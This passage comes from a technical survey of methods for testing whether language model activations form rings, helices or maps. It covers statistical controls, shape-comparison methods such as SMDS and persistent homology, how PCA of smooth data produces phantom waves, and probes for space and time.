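Another control replaces the fitted subspace with a random one of the same dimension. A random subspace does surprisingly well when the fit is to class means. Seven weekday means span six dimensions, and five random directions almost always preserve five of them, so they fit random labels as well as the top five principal components do.

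In interventions, by contrast, random subspaces are a weak baseline. Tiblias and colleagues found that adding noise to a fitted subspace of only two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy, while the same kind of noise had no detectable effect in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions. But three random directions in a 3,000-dimensional space hold on average only 0.1% of the variance, so noise there may disrupt little that the model uses. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their random subspaces match the fitted ones in dimension but not in variance. Comparing fitted subspaces with other principal components of similar variance would be a harder test.

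### Correcting for the search

Every chance level so far is for a single fit. In practice, researchers often try many layers and pairs of components and report the best fit. Twenty components give 190 pairs, or 6,080 planes across a model's 32 layers. If each of the 32 layers independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one would be 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true probability is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

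A search is more likely to turn up an ordered ring by chance when the ring has fewer items. Seven weekdays placed around a ring at random fall in calendar order once in 360 times, so a search through several hundred independent rings would probably find one in order. Twelve months would fall in order only once in 20 million times. Chance is therefore a much weaker explanation for the month rings than for the weekday rings that Engels and colleagues found by inspecting hundreds of feature groups.

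The most general correction is to repeat the entire search on every shuffle and compare the real best score with the best scores from the shuffles. Kumar and colleagues did this when looking for periods in number representations, comparing the observed power of a wave with the maximum over all frequencies in shuffled data.

Fixing the layer in advance is simpler. David and Fomin used the layer at three quarters of the model's depth throughout. At this layer, the rank correlation between the activations' distances and those on the imposed ring was 0.86 in Google's Gemma 31B and 0.80 in Alibaba's Qwen 27B. Choosing the best layer afterwards would have raised the correlation to 0.88 in Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

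### When a line and a circle fit equally well

A fit can pass all these tests without establishing the shape. In an experiment on turn-taking in chat, a 16-layer Llama model generated 50 conversations by playing both sides. Each token had a phase, which rose from 0 to 0.5 during the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 during the assistant's. One probe predicted the phase as a plain number, and another predicted its cosine and sine. On a held-out 20% of the tokens, both probes beat guessing the mean by about the same amount, but neither beat it when the activations were shuffled.

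The experimenter also searched for pairs of components that followed the same cycle a quarter-turn apart. At layer 12, PCs 4 and 6 traced a noisy ellipse. The experimenter corrected for this searching by repeating it on scrambled activations, and found only noise. The experimenter considered a helix the most likely shape because it combines a line and a circle.

The probe scores support a helix less strongly than they seem to, because the two probes have different targets. The table gives the $R^2$ each probe would reach without noise if the phases were evenly spread over a given shape.

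| Shape of the activations | Probe for the phase | Average of cosine and sine probes |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Circle | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Half circle | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Helix with one turn | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Similar scores are evidence against a plain line and a plain circle. But a half circle, which is an open curve, also gives similar scores. With noisy activations, a half circle would be hard to distinguish from a helix on these scores alone. Fitting the half circle and the helix in the encoding direction would be a fairer comparison, because both would then have to predict the same activations.

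The ellipse could also come from PCA itself, which can produce waves from any smoothly changing data, or from the rotations Llama uses to mark token positions, which could line up with rounds of similar length. Holding out individual tokens can put neighbours from one sentence in both the training and test sets, so holding out whole conversations would be safer.

### Comparing shapes by their distances

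Tiblias and colleagues treat the choice of shape as a problem of model selection. Their method, supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), starts from a label $y_i$ for each activation $x_i$ and a formula $d(y_i, y_j)$ for the distance between two labels on the proposed shape. It looks for a linear projection $W$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\right)^2.$$

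For a circle of dates, the labels run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and $d$ is the chord length $2\sin(\pi\lvert y_i - y_j\rvert)$.

Minimising the loss directly takes a lot of computation, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate it in two steps. Classical multidimensional scaling converts the table of ideal distances into coordinates, and ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 then predicts those coordinates from the activations. For a circle, the coordinates are the cosine and sine, apart from a shift and a rotation, so SMDS is essentially a circular probe with a different measure of success.

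That measure is the stress on held-out examples. If $p_{ij}$ is the distance between two held-out activations after projection and $q_{ij}$ is the distance between their labels on the proposed shape, the stress is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (p_{ij} - q_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}^2}.$$

A stress of 0 means that all the distances match. The paper reports $-\log S$, so higher scores are better.

The seven candidates were a line, a logarithmic line, a half circle, a logarithmic half circle, a circle, a circle measured in whole steps, and equidistant clusters. Tiblias and colleagues compared them on eight tasks, using three dimensions for every shape, in small and large Llama models and small Qwen and Gemma models. They found a circle for dates, a half circle for the dates of historical events, a logarithmic line for durations and for how often an event recurs, and clusters for seasons and parts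 of the day. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map or a cylinder.

The top-ranked shape often led by only a small margin. Tiblias and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, then applied a Friedman test, which checks whether some shapes consistently rank above others, and a Nemenyi test, which compares the shapes in pairs. For most tasks, the top shape was not significantly better than those ranked second to fourth.

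They then drew 500 bootstrap samples (random samples of the same data, with replacement) and reran the tests. Every task had a clear best-fitting shape except one that divided dates into warm and cold months. With only two categories there is a single distance to match, so almost any shape can match it.

The bootstrap result shows only that the ranking is stable within one dataset. The 500 resamples all reuse the same data, and adding more can make even a tiny difference statistically significant. On dates in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the circle scored 2.81 and the half circle 2.74, which correspond to stresses of about 0.060 and 0.065. The circle fits better, but not by enough to rule out a curve that doesn't quite close.

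Shuffling the labels shows what stress to expect by chance, which is not 1. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, shuffling raised the circle's stress from 0.15 to 0.37, so the circle is clearly better than chance. For clock times in Qwen 2.5 3B, it raised the stress only from 0.35 to 0.38. The circle was the best of the seven shapes for those clock times, but it barely fitted at the end of the prompt. There was a clear circle at the time expression itself. Tiblias and colleagues ran this control only for the winning shape in each case. Chance levels probably differ between shapes, so it would be better to compare each shape's stress with its own stress under shuffled labels.

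Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that stress scores are often "tightly clustered". They suggest that models may have several equally valid geometries and use different ones for different tasks. A simpler possibility is that the activations follow one curve that bends through many dimensions. Different projections of such a curve can resemble a line, an arc and a circle, and SMDS looks for the projection that best fits each candidate shape.

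### Comparing shapes by marginal likelihood

Before comparing shapes by marginal likelihood, Kumar and colleagues keep only the directions that separate the values of a quantity better than 99% of random shuffles do. At least one direction passed in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, so finding a quantity in the activations is an easy test to pass.

Within these directions, the test compares each named shape with a cubic polynomial, which represents a generic smooth curve. The best shape must lead the cubic by 5 nats, meaning the data are about 150 times as probable under the shape as under the cubic. If the quantity has six or fewer values, the required lead is 10 nats. For the highest grade, the shape must also rank first under nine combinations of random seeds and prior settings, and its held-out error can be at most 10% above that of the best alternative.

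The ribbon's success in these comparisons is a poor measure of how far the true shape departs from a helix. Marginal likelihood adds up evidence over all problems and coordinates, so it grows with the amount of data. For the main quantities, the strongly supported shapes had a median lead over the cubic of 10,866 nats. The ribbon has two more features than a single-period helix, but a standard approximation puts the penalty for them at only about 80 nats, given nine coordinates and GPT-J's 8,415 correctly solved additions. With so much data, a small but systematic change of radius is enough for the ribbon to win. The result also depends on the assumption that the remaining noise is independent and equally large in every direction.

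Even a well-supported shape can belong to a different quantity from the one the researcher was testing. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. If the model represents that partial product along some curve, averaging activations by the last digit of the answer will also produce a pattern. To detect this, Kumar and colleagues listed the related quantities in advance, removed the subspaces of those quantities from the activations and fitted the shape again. They call a shape "owned" if its lead over the cubic grows after the removal, and "inherited" otherwise.

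Only 253 of 1,330 shapes (19%) were owned. None of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries was owned. The clearest owned shape was for the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20, where the lead rose from 29,580 to 55,758 nats after the subspaces of the digits themselves were removed.

The rule is strict because a shape counts as inherited even if it loses only part of its lead and would still easily beat the cubic. The removal can also delete directions that belong to the quantity itself, so the 81% of shapes that count as inherited may include many that are partly the quantity's own. The test can also miss an inherited shape if the list omits a related quantity. The same could happen with calendar words, where a ring of zodiac signs, for example, might only reflect the months in which the signs fall.

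### Persistent homology

Unlike the methods above, which all start from a list of shapes and a set of labels, persistent homology looks for loops and other holes using only the distances between points. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which joins every two points at most $\varepsilon$ apart and fills in every triangle whose three sides are present. As $\varepsilon$ grows, separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill in. A barcode lists the values of $\varepsilon$ at which each loop appears and disappears. A loop that lasts over a long range of $\varepsilon$ suggests a ring.

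For seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at a distance of 0.87, when neighbours connect, and disappears at 1.95. For twelve points, it lasts from 0.52 to 1.73. If one of the seven weekdays lies far from the ring, the gap it leaves delays the loop until 1.56 and removes most of its lifetime. With so few points, one ambiguous word such as "May" can greatly weaken the evidence.

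The method is most useful for deciding whether a curve closes, which is hard to judge from a two-dimensional plot or from similar scores for a circle and a half circle. It also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. David and Fomin used it to compare prompts that arranged the weekdays in a cycle with prompts that arranged them in a family tree. Only the cycle prompts produced a dominant loop, which agreed with their other measures.

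A ring with the weekdays scrambled gives the same barcode as one with them in calendar order, so a researcher still needs labels to connect the ring with the calendar. The barcode also doesn't give dates or angles.

Counting holes may not even identify the type of shape. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) points out that different spaces can have the same numbers of holes. A torus has two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, and so does a sphere with two separate rings attached. To distinguish them, the paper also calculates how the loops combine. A hole count alone would not confirm the tori that Kumar and colleagues found.

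Noise makes loops hard to detect in the full activation space. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) tested loop detection on noisy circles and found that ordinary distances worked badly in only tens of dimensions. Distances based on a graph of the data worked in more than ten times as many dimensions before they also failed. Researchers can reduce the activations with PCA first, but then the result again depends on how many components they keep.

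A long bar also needs to be compared with chance, and different comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) found significant loops in 11 of 12 layers of a model trained on gene data. Against a null model that randomly rewired the connections, none of 24 tests was significant.

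## Why smooth data produces waves and circles

When the similarity between items falls smoothly with the distance between them, the principal components are waves, meaning that each item's score is close to a sine or cosine of its position. Plotting one wave against another gives a smooth figure such as an arc or a loop. Months, years and cities all tend to resemble their neighbours, so a circle or arc in the first two components may reflect this smoothness and nothing more specific about the model. This can be true even when a ring of months fits better than every shuffled ordering.

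### A chain and a ring of six points

PCA normally starts from the covariance matrix, but the same scores can be calculated from the similarities between the points,

$$G_{ij} = (x_i - \mu)\cdot(x_j - \mu).$$

If $u$ is a unit eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $\sqrt{\lambda}\,u$ lists every point's score on one component. The shape of a PCA plot therefore depends only on how similar the points are to one another.

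Two sets of six points, a chain and a ring, illustrate the consequences. The chain starts at (0,0,0,0,0) and changes one coordinate from 0 to 1 at each step until it reaches (1,1,1,1,1), so each step is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The ring follows the edges of a cube from (0,0,0) through (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1), and back to (0,0,0).

| Point | Chain: PC1, PC2 | Ring: PC1, PC2 |
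|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08, 0.50 | 0.82, 0 |
| 2 | 0.79, 0 | 0.41, 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.29, −0.50 | −0.41, 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.29, −0.50 | −0.82, 0 |
| 5 | −0.79, 0 | −0.41, −0.71 |
| 6 | −1.08, 0.50 | 0.41, −0.71 |
| Share of variance | 64%, 17% | 44%, 44% |

The chain becomes an arch, and the ring becomes a regular hexagon with all six points on a circle, even though its path only follows the edges of a cube.

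In the ring, the similarity between two points depends only on the number of steps between them: it is 0.75 for a point with itself, then 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. Suppose each point has the value $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle around the ring. Multiplying these values by a row of $G$ adds up the other points in pairs, one on each side, and

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) + \cos(\theta-\phi) = 2\cos\phi\,\cos\theta.$$

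Every pair contributes a multiple of $\cos\theta$, so the cosine is an eigenvector, and so is the sine. The same is true for any similarity that depends only on the gap between two points. If the similarity also falls steadily with distance, the wave that goes around once has the largest eigenvalue, because nearby points get the most weight and have nearly the same value on this wave.

Because the points at the ends of the chain have neighbours on only one side, PC1 goes through half a cycle from one end to the other, and PC2 goes through a full cycle. Since $\cos 2u = 2\cos^2 u - 1$, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, which statisticians call a horseshoe or arch. Plotting PC3 against PC1 gives an S-shaped curve. All these figures are Lissajous curves, the paths of a point whose two coordinates oscillate at fixed frequencies.

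### Random walks and phantom oscillations

A path needs no pattern at all to produce such curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied paths in which every step is random and independent of the others. They proved that for a long walk in very many dimensions, the score on component $k$ at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, and that the component's share of the variance is

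$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

PC1 therefore accounts for 61% of the variance and PC2 for another 15%, even if the walk is equally likely to move in any direction. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. The result holds for almost any distribution of steps with a mean of zero, as long as the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

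If a random walk has to return to its starting point, its principal components come in pairs with equal variance, and the first pair accounts for 61% of the total variance. A random closed loop therefore looks like a circle in the first two components.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these curves with the path that a network's parameters take during training. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the path in the middle of training looked almost identical to a random walk, but PC1 had more variance than the theory predicts and the ends of the parabola turned outward. They concluded that the parameters keep moving in a consistent direction over long stretches of training. The parabola itself is not evidence of this, because a random walk also produces one. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post about the same effect, points out that walks with momentum or changing step sizes produce different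 pictures, so the exact shape can help identify the kind of random process.

The neuroscientist Shinn called such waves "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper on PCA. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that these waves arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when similar signals are shifted relative to one another. For example, suppose every recording contains a single bump that arrives slightly early or late. Subtracting the average recording leaves a positive part on one side of the bump and a negative part on the other. PC1 then looks like one cycle of a wave, although no recording oscillates.

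Dyer and Kording also warn that very different datasets can have the same principal components. They illustrate this with a single Gaussian cloud, several separate clusters and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### When word statistics depend only on the gap

Karkada and colleagues trace the smoothness of calendar and year representations to the text that models learn from. Their theory is about word embeddings, which algorithms such as word2vec learn from how often words occur near each other. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together, the relevant matrix is

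$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry of $M$ is positive when two words occur together more often than expected by chance. Earlier work showed that the learned embeddings are approximately the leading eigenvectors of $M$, each multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. With enough dimensions, and if no eigenvalue is negative, the dot product of two word vectors equals their entry in $M$. The arrangement of the months then depends only on the 12-by-12 block of $M$ for the month names.

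The main assumption, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry, is that

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, \tilde{C}(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j).$$

Once we adjust for how common each month name is, March and May occur together as often as September and November, so the block for the months has the same structure as the similarity matrix of the six-point ring. Karkada and colleagues prove that for any evenly spaced set that wraps around, every principal component is a sine or cosine wave, whatever the function $\tilde{C}$.

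To calculate the sizes of the waves, they assume that similarity falls exponentially with distance, by a factor of $e$ over a distance $\sigma$. Positions run from −1 to 1, so a full year has length 2 and opposite months are 1 apart. Adding up the similarity over repeated years gives the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\,\big(a_1\cos k_1x,\ a_1\sin k_1x,\ a_2\cos k_2x,\ a_2\sin k_2x,\ \dots\big)$$

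for $N$ words, where, when $N$ is large,

$$k_n = \pi n, \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}.$$

Each pair of components forms a plane in which the words lie on a circle of radius $a_n\sqrt{2/N}$. Faster waves have smaller circles, so the wave that goes around once comes first. With $\sigma = 1$, which corresponds to six months, the first plane's share of the variance is

$$\frac{a_1^2}{\sum_n a_n^2} = \frac{1/(1+\pi^2)}{(\coth 1 - 1)/2} = \frac{0.0920}{0.1565} \approx 59\%.$$

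The second plane has 16% and the third 7%. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, or about 18 days, the first plane's share falls to 20%. So a perfectly regular ring can account for a small part of the variance.

The theory also explains why calendar rings bend out of their plane, a bend that Modell and colleagues had seen in Mistral 7B. The third component goes up and down twice around the ring, which gives it a saddle shape.

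A timeline doesn't wrap around, so its ends change the wavelengths. The formula for $a_n$ stays the same, but the values of $k$ now come from two conditions:

$$\tan k = -\sigma k \ \text{ (sine waves)}, \qquad \tan k = \frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2} \ \text{ (cosine waves)}.$$

For $\sigma = 1$, the first two solutions are $k = 2.03$ and $k = 3.29$. Across the whole timeline, the first wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle and the second about 1.05, so plotting them against each other gives an open curve. The two waves account for 45% and 20% of the variance, whereas the first two components of a ring account for equal shares.

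Similarity also falls exponentially in a random walk with a steady pull towards its centre, another process that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied. The predicted curve for years is therefore the same as the PCA curve of such a walk, and one cannot tell from the curve alone which process produced it.

### Tests on word embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words. They estimated $\sigma$ from the co-occurrence counts and compared the predicted curves with the embeddings. The embeddings come from the same counts, so the comparison tests whether a single exponential curve fits those counts well enough to predict their geometry.

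The months formed a closed ring, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted Lissajous curves. The waves' wavelengths and relative sizes matched the theory well, but their absolute sizes generally did not. One reason is that about half the eigenvalues of the actual matrix are negative, while the simplest version of the theory assumes that none are.

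The symmetry is only approximate. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years. The first two eigenvalues also differ for the month vectors from the smaller Wikipedia sample mentioned earlier, although exact symmetry would make them equal.

The evidence for language models is only a resemblance. Gemma 2 2B's activations for months and years have shapes similar to those of the word embeddings, but with extra structure. The model reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations. A theory based only on the gap between years cannot explain this similarity.

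Karkada and colleagues also compared maps of the 48 contiguous US states. In their model, the co-occurrence of two states depended only on the distance between them, so the leading components varied gradually across the country. The leading components of the word embeddings, of Google's text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and of Gemma 2 2B had similar patterns. But for Gemma 2 2B, they left out the first component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

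### Removing the link between months

The ring comes from more than months occurring near each other. Karkada and colleagues changed the counts so that every pair of months occurred together exactly as often as chance would predict, which set the whole month block of $M$ to zero. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions instead of the full 25,000. The months still formed a ring in calendar order, and the dot products between their embeddings closely matched the block's original values.

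The information is still present in how the months co-occur with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". December and January co-occur with thousands of seasonal words at similar rates, so compression gives them similar vectors even if they never occur together.

To test this explanation, the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no link between the months. The ring reappeared, but not when they used the words "one" to "seventeen" instead. Adding more helper words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than randomly chosen ones.

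The mathematical argument relies on the time of year influencing a large number of words, $N$. The eigenvalues for seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to $N$. Changing the 144 entries for the months is a disturbance of fixed size, so it hardly affects the leading eigenvectors when $N$ is large. Compression is essential because embeddings with the full number of dimensions could also reproduce the zeros between the months.

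### Correlated words in a compressed network

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reaches a similar conclusion with a different network. The researchers divided Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each. January occurred more often with February and December than with August. PCA on the columns for the twelve months gave a ring before any training.

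They then trained an autoencoder to compress each list of 10,000 words to 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The months again formed a ring in the network's weights. The network has too few dimensions to give every word a separate direction, so some words affect the reconstruction of others. This interference is useful if the words tend to occur together. For example, "December" in a chunk raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" is also present. When all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel out.

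The ring depended on how much the network had to compress. As the compressed layer grew, the months became nearly perpendicular and the ring disappeared, but the Roman numerals from I to X stayed in order. A smaller experiment with twelve artificial features showed the same dependence. The features formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions, and opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction.

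These results show that cyclic statistics alone do not guarantee a ring. In the word embeddings, training rewards dot products that match the co-occurrence statistics, so a ring remains even with the full number of dimensions if the links between months are intact. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, and with enough dimensions it can do that without placing similar months close together.

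### How many waves a linear readout needs

Because the components are waves, Karkada and colleagues can also calculate how well a linear probe can recover a word's position. The probe has to build a straight ramp out of waves, and its error comes from the fast waves it lacks. Let $\varepsilon^2(r)$ be the error with $r$ components, as a fraction of the variance in position. For a large, evenly spaced set on a ring,

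$$\varepsilon^2(r) \le \frac{12}{\pi^2(r-1)},$$

provided that slower waves have larger eigenvalues and that $r$ doesn't split a sine–cosine pair.

With ten components (five complete planes), the bound is 0.135 and the exact error is 0.11. With only the first plane, the exact error is 0.39 ($R^2 = 0.61$). The error falls slowly because position jumps from its highest to its lowest value where the ring closes, and smooth waves fit a jump poorly.

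In $D$ dimensions, the bound falls in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of components. Halving the bound takes about twice as many components on a line but four times as many on a map. Karkada and colleagues found roughly the predicted rate in the training data for calendar years, even though the proof covers only sets that wrap around and a timeline has ends.

An open chain has no jump, so a linear readout can do much better. Along a long random walk, PC1 is half a cosine wave, and a linear fit of elapsed time on PC1 has an $R^2$ of about 0.99. Smooth drift would therefore also produce accurate linear decoding of years from a few components.

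### Separating inherited structure from learned computation

A calendar ring in a language model has two main explanations. The model may have inherited the ring from word statistics, or learned it because a circle helps it calculate with months. Both can be true, since a model could use a shape it inherited. The waves are compatible with either explanation, and also with a random walk.

Two other properties, closure and order, are more informative about the data. PCA bends an open chain into an arch but does not join its ends, so a loop in several components suggests that December really is similar to January. PCA doesn't use the calendar labels, so finding the months in order is also informative, although any data in which neighbouring months are similar will tend to produce this order.

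The spectrum, or how the variance divides among the waves, gives the most detail. In smooth data, slower waves should have more variance, so a fast wave with a large share needs another explanation. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning to check a helix in a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei. The network's representations of proton numbers separated even from odd numbers in the leading components. Smoothness alone would make neighbouring numbers similar, so it cannot explain this split. The split can come from nuclear physics, since pairing between particles makes the binding energy depend on whether their number is even or odd.

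Kitouni and colleagues also found that the network kept most of its accuracy with only a few principal components. This shows that the components contain useful information, but it's weaker evidence against phantom oscillations. If the data change smoothly, slow waves summarize them efficiently, and a network could keep its accuracy for that reason alone.

Smoothness also does not easily explain the short periods of 2, 5 and 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in number representations. These periods could still come from patterns in how people write numbers rather than from the requirements of arithmetic.

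*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that a task can create a shape without correlations in the data. One network was trained to add numbers on a cycle, and another to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities. Each pair occurred only once across the training and test data, so no two numbers or cities were correlated. The first network still formed circles, and the second formed a map from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The second network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the map's coordinates were kept, and to 22% when they were removed.

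To separate the explanations for calendar words, a researcher could train a language model on text whose statistics disagree with the task. The researcher would keep calendar arithmetic correct, as in "two months after March is May", but scramble the months everywhere else. A ring in the scrambled order would favour inheritance, and a ring in calendar order would favour the task. Just removing sentences that mention two months would not be enough, because seasonal words can restore the ring. The arithmetic examples would also have to pair every month with every other month equally often, to avoid bringing back the calendar statistics.

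David and Fomin's experiment with scrambled weeks comes close to this test. The activations followed the order given in the prompt instead of the normal week, so the model was not simply reusing a fixed ring from training. But a statement such as "Monday follows Wednesday" also puts the two names close together, so days that are consecutive in the new order also co-occur in the prompt. Karkada and colleagues suggest that language models may track such co-occurrences within a prompt. Prompts that describe the new order without placing consecutive days near each other would test whether the model needs these co-occurrences.

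## What position on a fitted line or map measures

A probe for years or places turns every activation into a position. On a line, the position is one number, $w \cdot x + b$, and on a map it is two such numbers. On a curve, it is the latent coordinate of the point on the curve nearest to the projected activation. These positions can support three different claims.

| Claim | Usual test | What the test ignores |
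|---|---|---|
| The order is right | Rank correlation | Any stretching that preserves order |
| The relative distances are right | Pearson correlation on a line, Procrustes fit on a map | The origin and the unit |
| The absolute values are right | Held-out $R^2$, or the error in years or kilometres | Nothing |

The absolute values of a probe's predictions are the hardest to attribute to the model, because the training labels already contain such values and the regression fits its origin and scale to them. If a probe trained on the rest of France predicts Lyon's latitude correctly, that is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain anything proportional to latitude.

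### Six datasets of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark set out to extract a literal map of the world. They ran each name in six datasets through the model, recorded the activation at the name's last token and fitted a ridge regression at every layer. The table gives the held-out $R^2$ at 60% of the model's depth for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models. The last column gives the results with a neural network of 256 hidden neurons instead of the ridge regression.

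| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Network, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

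Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It also rose with model size, and Llama 2 did much better than the six Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

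The neural network did barely better than the linear probe, so they concluded that space and time are represented linearly, or can at least be read out linearly. But in *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that more complex probes consistently beat linear ones in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

Chen and colleagues also objected to measuring errors in degrees. Squared error treats 179° east and 179° west as 358 degrees apart, although they are only 2 degrees apart. It also gives a degree of longitude the same weight everywhere, although a degree at 60° north covers half the distance it does at the equator. They instead trained probes to minimise distance over the Earth's surface, and countries were better separated on the resulting map.

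Gurnee and Tegmark were concerned with density. An error of 500 km matters far more on the US East Coast than in Siberia, so they also reported a proximity error. For a place $i$ with true location $y_i$ and predicted location $\hat{y}_i$, it is

$$e_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,j : \|\hat{y}_j - y_i\| < \|\hat{y}_i - y_i\|\,\},$$

the share of all $n$ places whose predictions land closer to $y_i$ than the prediction for $i$ itself. If the prediction for Chicago misses by 300 km, and the predictions for 700 of 10,000 places fall within 300 km of Chicago, the proximity error is 0.07. Random guessing gives 0.5. Like a rank correlation, this measure depends on comparisons between places, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the distances are right.

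### Why order appears before values

When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to the top $k$ principal components, the rank correlation rose much faster with $k$ than $R^2$ did. They took this as further evidence that the model represents space and time. In their view, position accounts for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components, and the probe needs the remaining parameters to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or dates. One or two components were not enough because the first several mainly separated kinds of entity, such as cities from natural landmarks.

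Part of the gap between rank correlation and $R^2$ comes from how they are calculated. For a least-squares probe, $R^2$ is roughly the square of the Pearson correlation, while the rank correlation is usually close to the Pearson correlation. With normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.7 gives a rank correlation of 0.68 and an $R^2$ of 0.49. Noise in the probe's predictions could therefore produce this gap without any conversion between coordinate systems.

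Distortion can add to the gap. If a model spaces numbers exactly logarithmically along a line, and the numbers are evenly spread from near zero to a large maximum, the rank correlation is 1, but the best straight-line fit has an $R^2$ of only about 0.75. A probe with more components can combine them to straighten the line. To separate the two causes, a researcher could fit a flexible increasing curve from the probe's predictions to the true values. A large increase in $R^2$ means the positions were distorted, while little change means they were noisy.

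### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection to their own result. Suppose the model has no map, only a separate direction $u_c$ for membership of each country $c$, with all these directions perpendicular and of length one. A probe could then use the weights

$$w = \sum_c \text{latitude}_c\, u_c,$$

which give every place the average latitude of its country. The model would represent only the country, and the probe would have learned the geography from its labels.

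Such a probe would score very well. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted each place in the same world dataset from the average coordinates of its true country and reached an $R^2$ of 0.96, higher than any of the Llama 2 probes. For historical figures, using only the century of death gave an $R^2$ that rounds to 1.00. A high $R^2$ on the world dataset therefore cannot distinguish a map from a list of countries. The US dataset is more informative because a list of countries would score zero there, while the 70B model scored 0.864. However, a list of states could explain much of that score.

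To test the objection, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole block at a time, such as a country or a decade, and measured the proximity error on it. These are the averages for the 70B model.

| Dataset | Block | Block in training data | Block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
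| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubled, to 0.164, but stayed well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. However, 0.5 is too easy a baseline to beat. If every country had its own perpendicular direction, a probe that had never been trained on France would put all French places at the average location of the training data. For places spread evenly over a disc, always guessing the middle gives a proximity error of about 0.29. The true figure depends on how the dataset's places are distributed, but 0.164 is probably less impressive than the comparison with 0.5 suggests.

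On the maps of held-out countries, the probe tended to put a country in the right direction from the centre but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises the conversion to human coordinates. The result counts against the idea that the model stores countries as a list of unrelated items, because the probe would then have no way to tell which direction a new country lies in. As they acknowledge, it doesn't count against a hierarchy of categories. A probe trained on Spain, Italy and Germany could place France using features for Europe or for Romance languages. The small increases for time blocks are even less informative, since most held-out decades have training data from before and after them.

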